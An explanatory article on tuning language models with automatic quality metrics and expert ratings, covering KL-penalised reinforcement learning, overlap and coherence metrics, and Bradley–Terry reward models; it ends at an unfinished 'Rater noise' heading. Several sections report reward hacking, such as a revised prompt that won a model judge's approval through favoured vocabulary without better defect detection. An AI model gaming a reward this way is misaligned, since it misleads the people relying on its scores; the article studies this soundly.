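# Tuning language model text with automatic quality metrics and expert ratings

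## What tuning on a score adds to prompting

In tuning on a score, a program or a panel of readers gives each of a language model's texts a number for its quality. Engineers use the numbers either to pick one text out of several or to adjust the model so that it writes high-scoring texts more often. They usually adjust the model with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system makes many attempts, gets a number for each, and shifts towards whatever earned the higher numbers. Changing the prompt, the text the model starts from, takes less work, so the case for using scores depends on what a prompt can't do.

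### Sampling and prompting

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again, until it picks an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Setting a parameter called temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones rarer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a temperature of 0.7 for short story continuations.

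Running the same prompt twice usually produces two different texts, so it helps to think of the model as a probability distribution over whole outputs, given a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this is called a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt plus the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and a number that typically arrives only once the text is complete as the reward. The base model is the policy before tuning.

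A prompt sets the opening of the text without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The rest of the text comes from the same distribution, conditioned on a different beginning. One added line can change the output considerably, but prompting has limits. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) worked out some of them in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, using networks small enough to compare with the exact mathematics.

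The researchers trained the networks on sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with a random bias, so that the networks learned to estimate the bias from the flips so far. A prompt for such a network is a short run of flips placed before the sequence. If the target is a single coin with a bias of 0.2, a prompt can in theory work, because a long enough run of flips in the right proportion fixes the estimate at 0.2. If half of the sequences instead come from a coin with bias 0.2 and half from one with bias 0.8, the network has to treat both values as possible and rule out everything in between, but extra flips narrow the estimate to one value. Tuning all the weights got the networks to the best possible predictions on this mixture. No prompt did, even when the researchers replaced ordinary tokens with freely adjustable vectors and lengthened the prompt from 6 to 25 of them.

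Coins are a long way from prose, and Genewein and colleagues tuned the weights on example sequences, with no score involved. I.e. the result concerns what weights can reach, and says nothing about whether a score would lead there. Proofs about transformers, the network design behind most current language models, point in a similar direction:

- *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a dataset of two examples that no prompt, however long, can make a fixed single-layer transformer reproduce.
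- *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) puts a ceiling on how much new information a transformer can take from a prompt of any length.
- *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) covers prompts made of ordinary text, and proves that prompts of polynomial length can't make a fixed transformer solve every task to arbitrary accuracy.

These are worst-case results, and none of them shows that prompting can't produce some particular kind of good writing. A prompt may well be enough when the desired change can be stated as an instruction, such as a format or a domain rule. The more common problem is that much of what makes a text good is hard to state as an instruction. An engineer can write "be coherent" in the prompt, but the prompt doesn't measure whether the output is coherent.

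### Choosing outputs and shifting the policy

A score provides that measurement. It can come from an automatic metric, which is a fixed procedure that computes a number from the text without a human reader, or from ratings by expert readers. Ratings are slow to collect, and training needs a great many of them. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues had 5,000 human comparisons but ran two million sampled texts through training. The missing ratings usually come from a reward model, a second model that learns from the human judgements to predict how people would rate a new text. The number that tuning tries to raise is called the reward, whatever its source.

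The simplest use of a reward is selection, in which the model writes several texts for the same prompt and a program scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the model. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that every returned text was sampled from the base model, so a text that turns up once in a million samples will almost never be among eight candidates.

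Training instead uses the scores to change the model's weights, so that high-scoring texts become more probable on the first sample. The tuned model can then routinely write things the base model would almost never write. Selection requires extra samples on every request, while most of the work of training happens up front. However, nobody can tell what training changed in the model just by reading its weights.

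Prompting and tuning overlap somewhat, because engineers can also revise a prompt repeatedly against a score. Wahi treats this as a third way of optimising, next to selection and training. The prompt still only conditions a fixed distribution, but engineers now choose which prompt to keep using feedback on actual outputs.

### The objective

Training a language model only to maximise its average reward can make its text less varied. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why. If one text scores higher than all others, the policy with the highest average reward writes that text every time. This would be a problem even if the reward were perfect and the top-scoring story really were the best, because people want a model that can tell more than one story. The paper lists translation, summarisation and story generation among the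 tasks where researchers saw fluency or variety drop in this way.

The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the base model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt and y an output. π is the policy under tuning and π₀ the base model. r(x, y) is the reward, and E[...] is its average over outputs that π writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀:

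KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over outputs y that π writes, of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

If the two distributions are the same, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the divergence is 0. If the texts the tuned policy writes are typically twice as probable as they were before tuning, the divergence is about log 2, or 0.69. β sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given move away from the base model. When β is zero, the base model drops out of the formula, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and nothing in it prevents tuning from erasing what the model had learned.

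Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the outputs varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's predictions are reliable. For their style tasks, they asked people to judge only style and relied on closeness to the base model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The objective has an exact solution, and Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives it in a few lines. Take the derivative of the objective with respect to the probability of one output, add a term that keeps all the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero. What remains is

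log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) = r(x, y)/β − constant

with the same constant for every output. Exponentiating both sides gives

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the base model's probability for an output by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. Only differences in reward between outputs matter. If β is 0.2 and one output scores 0.2 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. A very large β leaves the base model almost unchanged, and as β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring output.

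Wahi gives a toy example with five possible outputs, each with a true quality and a reward. Some of the rewards are wrong. The last two columns below come from putting Wahi's numbers into the formula.

| Output | True quality | Reward | Base model | Tuned, β = 0.2 | Tuned, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 50% | 3% | 0% |
| b | 0.50 | 0.45 | 30% | 17% | 0% |
| c | 0.90 | 0.80 | 16% | 54% | 20% |
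| d | 0.40 | 0.92 | 3.5% | 21% | 47% |
| e | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| Average reward | | | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Average true quality | | | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Moderate tuning mostly moves probability from the worthless output a to the good output c, and quality doubles. With a penalty a quarter as large, the reward keeps rising but quality loses most of that gain, because the model now mostly produces d and e, which were rare before tuning and which the reward overrates. In this example, selection also raises quality at first and then lowers it. With four samples per request, the chance of returning c rises from 16% to 44%. With thousands of samples, selection returns e nearly every time, and average quality falls close to 0.1, well below the base model's.

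Fan stresses that real training only approximates this solution. A language model has too many possible outputs to list, so no one can compute Z(x), and the algorithms work from samples. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways tuning can fail. The formula may describe the wrong target, or the algorithm may not reach the target, and a better algorithm helps only with the second problem. They also treat filtering and training as two ways to reach a distribution that someone has to specify first.

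### Proxy and quality

The table has a column for true quality, which real projects lack. In arithmetic or programming, a checker can compare the answer with a key or run the code against tests, so the reward can come fairly close to what people want. (The objective is the same in both cases, and only the source of r differs.) A story or an essay has no answer key. Many different texts would be good answers to the same prompt, and competent readers disagree about which is best. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four short texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on positive sentiment and 46% on summaries.

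The reward for open-ended text is a proxy for quality, so tuning can raise the reward without improving the text. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) used reinforcement learning to tune an English–French system on BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44. The comparison covered only 500 sentences and the gain in BLEU was small, so the raters may have missed a real improvement. Because the benefit was in doubt, the paper left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

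A metric score can also fall while human judgments improve in some respects. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) describes training on BLEURT, a metric that is itself a trained model. On Japanese–English, BLEU dropped from 28.81 to 20.75. But crowdworkers who compared translations for three language pairs found that the new systems left out less of the meaning, though gains in adequacy were uneven.

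Prompts that engineers revise against a score can have the same problem. Wahi reports that in one production system, a single revision raised the share of outputs that passed a model judge's check on their reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision at finding defects, which was its actual job, hadn't changed. This is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls.

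### A short history

For a long time, engineers trained text generators only to predict the next word of existing texts. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) objected that such a model trains on human-written openings but then has to continue its own, so its errors accumulate. They also objected that training grades single words while evaluation grades whole texts. They instead used reinforcement learning with BLEU or ROUGE-2, a similar overlap measure for summaries, as the reward, and much of the work over the next few years also used overlap scores as rewards. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the overlap score with a reward model trained on human choices, and people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time. OpenAI applied this approach at scale in 2022 with InstructGPT.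 By 2025 and 2026, researchers were also using language models as judges that grade the text directly, in some setups against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Yang and colleagues now count such judges as one of the three main sources of reward, alongside learned reward models and fixed rules.

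## Automatic measures of coherence, distinctiveness and similarity

An automatic metric is the source of reward that takes the least work, because nobody has to read the texts. But training pushes the model towards whatever texts score highest, and for most of the metrics below, it's easy to write a worthless text that scores at or near the maximum.

### Similarity to a reference

BLEU and ROUGE compare an output with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. Both count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU calculates the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. A very short output could easily get high shares, so BLEU lowers the score of any output that is shorter than the reference. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 calculate the share of the reference's single words and word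 pairs, respectively, that also occur in the output. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers usually balance ROUGE against the share of the output that matches the reference, because otherwise an output could score well just by being long.

Suppose the reference is "The meeting was postponed until Friday". The output "The meeting was not postponed until Friday" means the opposite, yet six of its seven words and four of its six word pairs occur in the reference. "They put the session off to Friday" gets the meaning right, but shares only two of its seven words and none of its word pairs with the reference.

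An exact copy of the reference would get a perfect score. A model doesn't have the reference when it writes, but it can still take shortcuts. News articles tend to put their main points first, so a program can summarise one by copying its first three sentences. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) report in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* that this program scores 39.2 on ROUGE-1 for a large set of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Their own network scored 38.30 when they trained it only to predict the next word of human summaries.

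Newer metrics compare meanings instead of words. A network turns a sentence or a text into an embedding, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. COMET, a translation metric, embeds the source sentence, the translation and the reference, then uses a network trained on human ratings to predict how a person would rate the translation. BLEURT is also trained to predict human ratings. Such metrics can give a high score to a paraphrase that BLEU would score low, but there is no formula that shows which texts a trained network overrates.

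Embeddings can also be used to compare the output with its source instead of a reference. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a reward this way in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*. A language model lists the topics of each source article and of the summary, and a second network embeds them. Coverage is the average cosine similarity between each of the article's topics and the closest topic in the summary. Precision is the same average taken over the summary's topics, each matched to the closest topic in the article. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. This reward does not limit length, and in early trials some summaries reached five times the target length, so the researchers added a second reward that decreases as the summary's length departs from the target.

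Similarity to a reference is a poor goal for a story or an essay, because a high score only means that the model's text resembles the reference, which is just one of many possible good texts.

### Coherence

People use the word coherence for different things. Whitammer, Wang and Jojic (2021) remark in *Coherence boosting* that definitions of coherence in the literature on evaluating generated language are very incoherent. *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) usefully distinguishes cohesion, where each sentence fits the next, from coherence, where all the sentences together form a meaningful whole.

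The simplest metric embeds every sentence and averages the cosine similarity of neighbours:

coherence = average of cos(eᵢ, eᵢ₊₁) over all neighbouring sentences i and i+1

This is really a measure of cohesion, and a crude one. If a text repeats "The river rose overnight" ten times, all nine pairs of neighbouring sentences are identical, so every cosine is exactly 1 and the text gets a perfect score. A good paragraph scores lower because each sentence adds something. The best texts therefore score somewhere in the middle of the scale, and a reward that keeps rising towards 1 trains the model to score higher than they do.

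A second approach trains a classifier to tell real texts from broken ones. Cho and colleagues took ten sentences from each of a set of hotel and restaurant reviews and split them into two halves. They made false pairs by attaching the second half of another review, shuffling the sentences of the true second half, or doing both. Their network turns each half into a vector, scores the pair by the cosine of the two vectors, and is trained to score true pairs above false ones. One review complained about an overpriced hotel. After the average score for false continuations was subtracted, its true continuation, about uncomfortable beds and incompetent staff, scored +0.37, while a continuation from a different review, which praised the staff's restaurant tips and the clean rooms, scored −0.20.

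Repeating a sentence can't inflate this network's coherence score in quite the same way, but scrambling the words inside every sentence leaves the score unchanged. This is because the network represents a sentence by the average of its word vectors, which doesn't depend on their order. Cho and colleagues addressed this with a second network for cohesion, which takes the words in order and is trained against sentences with shuffled words.

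One of Whitammer and colleagues' metrics for links over longer distances is the share of a text's distinct words that recur at least 50 tokens after their first appearance. Staying on one subject raises the score because the subject's vocabulary recurs, but printing any passage of 50 or more tokens twice gives a score of 100%. The researchers therefore tried to match the score of human text rather than maximize it. They had GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continue the first sentences of 5,000 web articles, and looked for settings that brought the score close to the human articles' 15.95%. Plain sampling gave 12.92%, and sampling at a temperature of 0.9 gave 16.36%. Aiming for the human value removes the incentive to repeat without end, but it doesn't guarantee good text, since a bad text can also have a normal rate of repetition.

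In topic modelling, coherence is a property of word lists. A topic model sorts a collection of documents into themes and represents each theme by its most heavily weighted words. The usual score checks how much more often two of these words occur in the same documents than chance would predict:

PMI(w₁, w₂) = log( p(w₁, w₂) / (p(w₁) p(w₂)) )

and averages this over all pairs. Two rare words that only ever occur together, like the halves of an unusual name, score very high, although they may say little about any theme. Another check looks for intruders, words that don't belong. In Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Neural Topic Modeling with Large Language Models in the Loop*, a language model gets a list containing "book", "university" and "science" and strikes out "bank", "vote" and "surrender", and the share of words that survive serves as a confidence score. Neither check involves sentences,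 so a bare list of related words would do as well as an essay.

Finally, an engineer can use a judge model to grade the text. It would probably give low scores to the repeated sentence and the scrambled words. Its weaknesses depend on the prompt and are harder to find by inspection. For example, if the engineer prompts it to rate how natural the output is compared with an original text, it is hard for any output to score higher than a copy of the original.

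### Distinctiveness

Counting repeated n-grams within a text gives distinct-n:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

"The cat sat on the mat" has six words, five of them different, so its distinct-1 is 0.83, and its distinct-2 is 1 because no word pair recurs. Longer texts score lower simply because they reuse more words, so comparisons only make sense between texts of similar length. Words picked at random from a large dictionary score close to 1.

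*Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) used distinct-4 as a reward for GPT-2. Such models often fall into loops when they always pick the most likely next token. Training alternated between an existing method that directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens, reward training, and ordinary next-word training on Wikipedia articles. When the smaller model always picked the most likely token, the share of repeated 4-grams fell from 5.6% under the existing method to between 0.5% and 0.9%, depending on the weight of the reward. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, barely changed. The ordinary training presumably helped, since random words would also have satisfied the reward. The gain was mostly limited to always picking the most likely token, because every variant already repeated fewer than 1% of its 4-grams when tokens were sampled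 from the likeliest ones that together held 90% of the probability.

Distinct-n within one text can't detect whether a model writes the same text every time, so Cho and colleagues also count distinct n-grams across all of a model's outputs. Self-BLEU also measures variety across outputs. It computes BLEU for each output with all the others as references and averages the results, so a lower number means more variety. In the GPT-2 experiment, human articles had a self-BLEU of 0.31, plain sampling gave 0.28, and a temperature of 0.9 gave 0.35. Lower isn't always better, because the plainly sampled texts are already more varied than the human ones, and outputs of random characters would share no n-grams and score zero.

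Both measures miss the similarity between two outputs that tell the same story in different words, but embedding distance captures it. A text's embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between its embedding and those of the other texts.

Distinctiveness can also be defined by how well someone can match a text to its source. A reader sees one output and several prompts, and the score is how often the reader picks the right prompt. A bland text fits all the prompts, so the reader has to guess. A program can also do the matching. Cho and colleagues gave their coherence network the first half of a review, along with the true second half and 100 false ones. The better version of the network ranked the true half first 26% of the time for hotel reviews and 39% for Yelp reviews, where chance is about 1%. Gibberish fails this test, which is an advantage over the other measures of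 distinctiveness, but a text that quotes its prompt passes easily even if it offers nothing else.

### Three scenarios

Suppose a model writes three answers to a prompt asking how a coastal city might lose its water supply. Texts A and B describe a long drought, with nearly the same steps. Text C describes an attack on the pumping stations, but its sentences don't connect well. The coherence scores and similarities in this example are invented.

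| Text | Coherence | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | – | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.9 | – | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | 0.75 |

A text's distinctiveness is one minus its mean similarity to the other two texts. For A, that is 1 − (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.40. The two scores rank the texts in opposite orders, so an engineer who wants both qualities has to decide how to combine the scores.

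A's distinctiveness depends on the other texts in the batch. Removing B raises it from 0.40 to 0.70, even though A hasn't changed. If we instead keep B and add a fourth text, D, made of random words and with a similarity of 0.05 to each of the others, D gets a distinctiveness of 0.95, well above C's. Adding D also raises the other texts' scores, including A's, which rises to 0.58. The batch average rises from 0.53 to 0.74, so a model could raise its average by including nonsense. If D is one sentence repeated ten times, it scores 1.00 on adjacent-sentence coherence, higher than A.

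### Agreement with readers

People who defend a metric usually cite its correlation with human ratings. One way to compute this is to average the metric over each system's outputs and check whether it ranks the systems in the same order as readers do. Errors on single texts partly cancel in the averages, so a metric can do well on this test and still be bad at telling which of two texts is better. A metric used as a reward has to rank single texts, which is harder because they are outputs of one model for the same prompt and are often much alike.

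Researchers questioned overlap metrics early on, even for comparing systems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) noted a wide debate over whether BLEU and perplexity reflect the quality of a chatbot's replies, and used neither in their evaluation.

A metric can also agree with people on ordinary text but stop agreeing once a model trains on it. Sun, Yang and Yousefzadeh (2020) give a small example in *Improving Language Generation with Sentence Coherence Objective*. They trained a classifier to tell whether two sentences come from the same paragraph. It was right 94% of the time, and a person was right on 46 of 50 cases (92%), so they concluded that the classifier was a good indicator of coherence. They then used it as a reward for GPT-2 and also changed the network to feed an embedding of the prompt into every prediction.

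Given an opening sentence about severe breathing problems, the tuned model produced a long passage about pneumonia, burns, patients and caregivers. It also wrote that "stale bun cooking can make a fine meal" and that salt is a source of antibiotics. The researchers consider this significantly more consistent than the untuned output, which had drifted to seatbelts and airbags, though they concede that the wording is sometimes less natural. The tuned passage does stay closer to medicine, but it isn't coherent. The false pairs in training were random sentences from the whole collection, so the classifier could reach 94% by checking for a shared topic, which is what the reward produced. One example can't show how typical this was, but it does show that high accuracy on real sentences is a poor guide to what the classifier will reward in generated ones.

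### Metrics as rewards, 2016 to 2018

The dialogue experiment by Li and colleagues was an early attempt to write down what makes a good conversation and train on it. Chatbots of the time answered "I don't know" to almost anything, because the reply is common and fits nearly every question. The researchers let two copies of a model talk to each other for up to five turns, starting from lines of film subtitles, and gave each turn a reward with three parts:

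- Ease of answering. They listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and took the negative average log probability that a standard chatbot would answer the turn with one of them.
- Information flow. This is −log of the cosine similarity between a speaker's turn and the same speaker's previous one.
- Semantic coherence. This adds the log probability of the turn given the two turns before it to the log probability of the previous turn given this one, each divided by length.

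The weights were 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, with the largest on coherence. This makes sense because the information-flow part rewards a speaker for changing the subject, even at random. If a speaker's two turns have a cosine of 0.9, it gives a reward of 0.11, and if they have a cosine of 0.1, it gives 2.3. The reward grows without limit as the turns become unrelated. Li and colleagues wanted the coherence part to stop replies that are highly rewarded but ungrammatical or incoherent, and the survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes it as mostly a counterweight to the other two. The second term of the coherence part is also a matching test of the kind described above. "I don't know" could follow any question, so the question is hard to recover from it.

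According to the paper's human judges and automatic counts of length and diversity, the tuned model gave more interactive replies and kept conversations going for longer. In one printed sample, the reward delayed the conversation's collapse but didn't prevent it. The earlier model gets stuck on "See you later" from the third turn, while the tuned model produces six turns about a trip to a police station before one speaker says "I don't know what you are talking about", which is on the list of dull replies.

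Cho and colleagues later objected that nobody could tell which part of the reward was responsible for the results, because Li and colleagues never tested the parts separately. *Learning as Conversation* (2022) ran such a test on a different system, a bot that teaches people about a topic. Rewarding only coverage of the source material raised coverage, but coherence was so low that the bot did worse overall than the untuned baseline. Rewarding only coherence produced coherent conversations that conveyed too little.

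Paulus and colleagues trained their summariser on ROUGE. They were aware of the risk, and wrote that a model could raise such a score without becoming more readable or relevant. They therefore also tried a mixed objective, a weighted sum of the ROUGE reward and ordinary next-word training on human summaries. The second part plays much the same role as the KL penalty, in that it keeps the model close to normal prose. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, they got these scores:

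| Summariser | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first three sentences | 39.2 | 15.7 | 35.5 |
| Next-word training | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 |

The pure reward model has the highest ROUGE scores by a clear margin, including the 41.16 reported in the paper's abstract, but human readers found its summaries harder to read than those from the combined training. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) compared its own system with this work but left out the pure reward model's scores because of the model's poor readability. The ROUGE gap was much smaller on New York Times articles, where the combined training had a ROUGE-1 of 47.03, against 47.22 for the reward alone.

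ROUGE may still be useful as a reward. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018), people judged a model trained on ROUGE plus rewards for salient phrases and logical entailment to be better than an earlier summariser on both relevance and readability. They compared whole systems, so the result can't show how much ROUGE contributed.

Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018), in *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, chose cooking recipes, where the order of steps matters. They trained two scoring networks, which they call teachers, to rate how well a sequence of steps follows the structure of real recipes, and used the ratings as a reward. They report that this produced more coherent and less repetitive text than next-word training or reinforcement learning on commonly used scores. Cho and colleagues argue that the reward may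 be too narrow, because it favours the correct order over the reverse one, while a text with many sentences can be out of order in many other ways. Recipes are also an unusually easy test, since most essays would still make sense with two paragraphs swapped.

Cho and colleagues used their own two networks as rewards, with equal weight, and continued next-word training alongside. The model read the first five sentences of a review and wrote the next five. On hotel reviews, BLEU-4 against the real continuation rose from 0.19 to 0.24, and variety was maintained, as the counts of different n-grams hardly changed. The cohesion reward alone reached 0.27, which is one more reason not to give BLEU much weight here. Crowdworkers compared 200 outputs. On coherence, they preferred the tuned model in 37% of judgements and the untuned one in 32%, with the rest neutral. Against the real reviews, they preferred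 the tuned model in 29% and the real review in 40%.

A gap of five points is modest. The researchers had also removed workers who preferred the model to the human text more than 40% of the time, treating them as likely spammers. That rule would often exclude people who clicked at random, but also people who honestly liked the model's reviews. It therefore lowers the model's results against human text almost by construction, and its effect on the comparison between the two models is hard to guess. Still, this experiment comes closest to the hoped-for result, because the metrics and the readers' preferences at least moved in the same direction.

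### A judged reward from 2026

Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, use a language model instead of the trained classifier to judge coherence. Their system rewrites encyclopedia articles for learners of English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, using only words that a learner at a given level should know. Asking for this in a prompt didn't work well. For the easiest English level, only 45% of the content words in GPT-5.2's rewrites were at that level. They instead tuned a small model with 4 billion parameters on a weighted sum of three rewards. The first, with a weight of 2, is the increase in the share of easy words over the original. The second, with a weight of 1, checks sentence by sentence whether the original and the rewrite imply each other.

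Coherence is the third, also with a weight of 1. A larger model compares the rewrite with the original and grades its naturalness from 0 to 100, with instructions to mark down repeated template phrases heavily. Dividing by 100 gives a score s, and the reward is

r = max(1 − ((1 − s)/(1 − 0.6))², 0) − 0.05 · J

J is the Jaccard similarity between the sets of too-difficult words in the original and in the rewrite, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. A rewrite that keeps every too-difficult word has a J of 1 and loses 0.05.

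The squared penalty deducts more for each further loss of coherence. It deducts 0.19 when the score falls from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.31 from 0.8 to 0.7, and 0.44 from 0.7 to 0.6, where nothing is left to deduct. A linear penalty with the same end points would deduct 0.25 for every drop of 0.1. The researchers found that a linear penalty consistently led to rather unnatural text. They don't explain this in detail, but a plausible reason is that a model under a linear penalty can keep giving up naturalness for easy words at the same deduction, however bad the prose has become.

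The copying penalty looks small next to this. In a rough calculation, a verbatim copy gains nothing on vocabulary but gets about 1 for meaning and, if the judge gives it full marks, 0.95 for coherence, for a total of about 1.95. The tuned model's average scores give around 2.2 in the same formula, which suggests that copying scores only a little worse than rewriting.

Jeong and colleagues also trained versions without one of the rewards. The scores below are percentages or points out of 100, averaged over languages and levels.

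| Training | Easy words | Meaning kept | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2 | 69.5 | 88.7 |
| All three rewards | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Without the meaning reward | 84.0 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
| Without the coherence reward | 88.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 |

Without the coherence reward, the model uses even more easy words, and its coherence score falls into the range that the judge's instructions describe as frequently unnatural. The vocabulary and meaning rewards evidently don't prevent bad prose. With all three rewards, judged coherence is still lower than before tuning. Part of that drop may come from the measure, since the judge compares each rewrite with its original, and the paper notes that such scores tend to fall as the two texts become less similar.

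Some of the drop is real, as in one rewrite for beginners where the astronaut Judith Resnik becomes "an American person who worked in electricity, software, medicine, flew planes" and dies in the Space Shuttle Challenger "problem". The researchers used two other models for the final scores to avoid grading the model with the judge it had trained on, although one is from the same family as both that judge and the tuned model. They acknowledge that their evidence for coherence and preserved meaning comes largely from automatic measures, and that it may take long-term studies with people to find out whether the rewrites help learners.

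## Turning expert ratings into a reward

The best argument for asking people instead of computing a metric is that any reader can see that one sentence repeated ten times isn't a good paragraph. To build a reward model from people's judgements, engineers have to choose raters, decide what they should record, collect the judgements, fit the model, and test it on held-out judgements. A mistake at any of these steps affects the reward.

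### Scales, choices, errors and edits

Ziegler and colleagues started with ratings from 1 to 10 but abandoned them. Good labellers often ranked texts alike but used the numbers differently, so each person's scores needed rescaling. When most scores were 7s and 8s, careless labellers could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training as labellers adjusted to the policy's changing output.

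In the final version, a labeller saw four texts and picked the best. This avoids the problem of labellers using a rating scale differently, since a strict labeller and a lenient one can pick the same text. Showing four texts instead of two also lets the labeller judge more texts for each prompt they read. However, the choice comes without a reason, and the labeller has to weigh different kinds of faults against each other, such as a wrong fact in one summary and a missing point in another. Two texts may also be equally bad, as Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) point out in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, but the labeller still has to pick one.

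Marked errors contain more detail. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues asked professional translators to highlight the errors in each translated sentence and label their type and severity. A major error, such as a mistranslation, adds 5 points to the sentence's score, a minor one adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A sentence too garbled to analyse gets 25, the worst possible score. A sentence with one serious mistranslation, one awkward phrase and one wrong quotation mark scores 6.1, and a perfect sentence scores 0. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, and 5 gave the best balance between ranking systems consistently and telling them apart. The method suits translation because the source text determines most of what counts as an error. It is harder to apply to stories, where a dull ending is a serious fault but it's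 hard to say which words to highlight.

To reduce the ambiguity of choices, Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to describe a text's problems or correct them. Two labellers may disagree about which problem matters most but agree that both problems are real. A corrected version also provides a comparison without further labelling, because the edited text is presumably better than the draft. More recently, *EnGRICH* (2026) describes reward models that learn from written critiques.

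### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn pairwise choices into a reward, engineers usually use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each text a number r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

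The reward model computes r from the text. It is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. For each pair in the data, the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

When both texts have the same reward, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen text's reward is higher by 2, and rises to 2.13 if it is lower by 2. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss. Each pair's effect on the reward gap is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong choice, so confident mistakes have much more effect than pairs the model already gets right by a wide margin. For choices among four texts, Ziegler and colleagues used e^r for the chosen text divided by the sum of e^r over all four, which reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula for two texts.

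Adding 10 to every reward would not change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) sets it so that human-written summaries score 0 on average.

The reward gap between two texts measures how reliably readers prefer one, not how much better it is. The fitted gap is large if every reader finds A very slightly better than B. But if six readers in ten love C and the other four hate it, C's lead over a bland alternative is only about 0.4. A policy tuned on this reward therefore gains more from small improvements that everybody notices than from a bold choice that divides readers.

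Researchers still use the method for qualities that are hard to write down. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tuned a counselling model on a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. They argue that such a reward can capture properties that no list of criteria would fully cover.

### Rater noise

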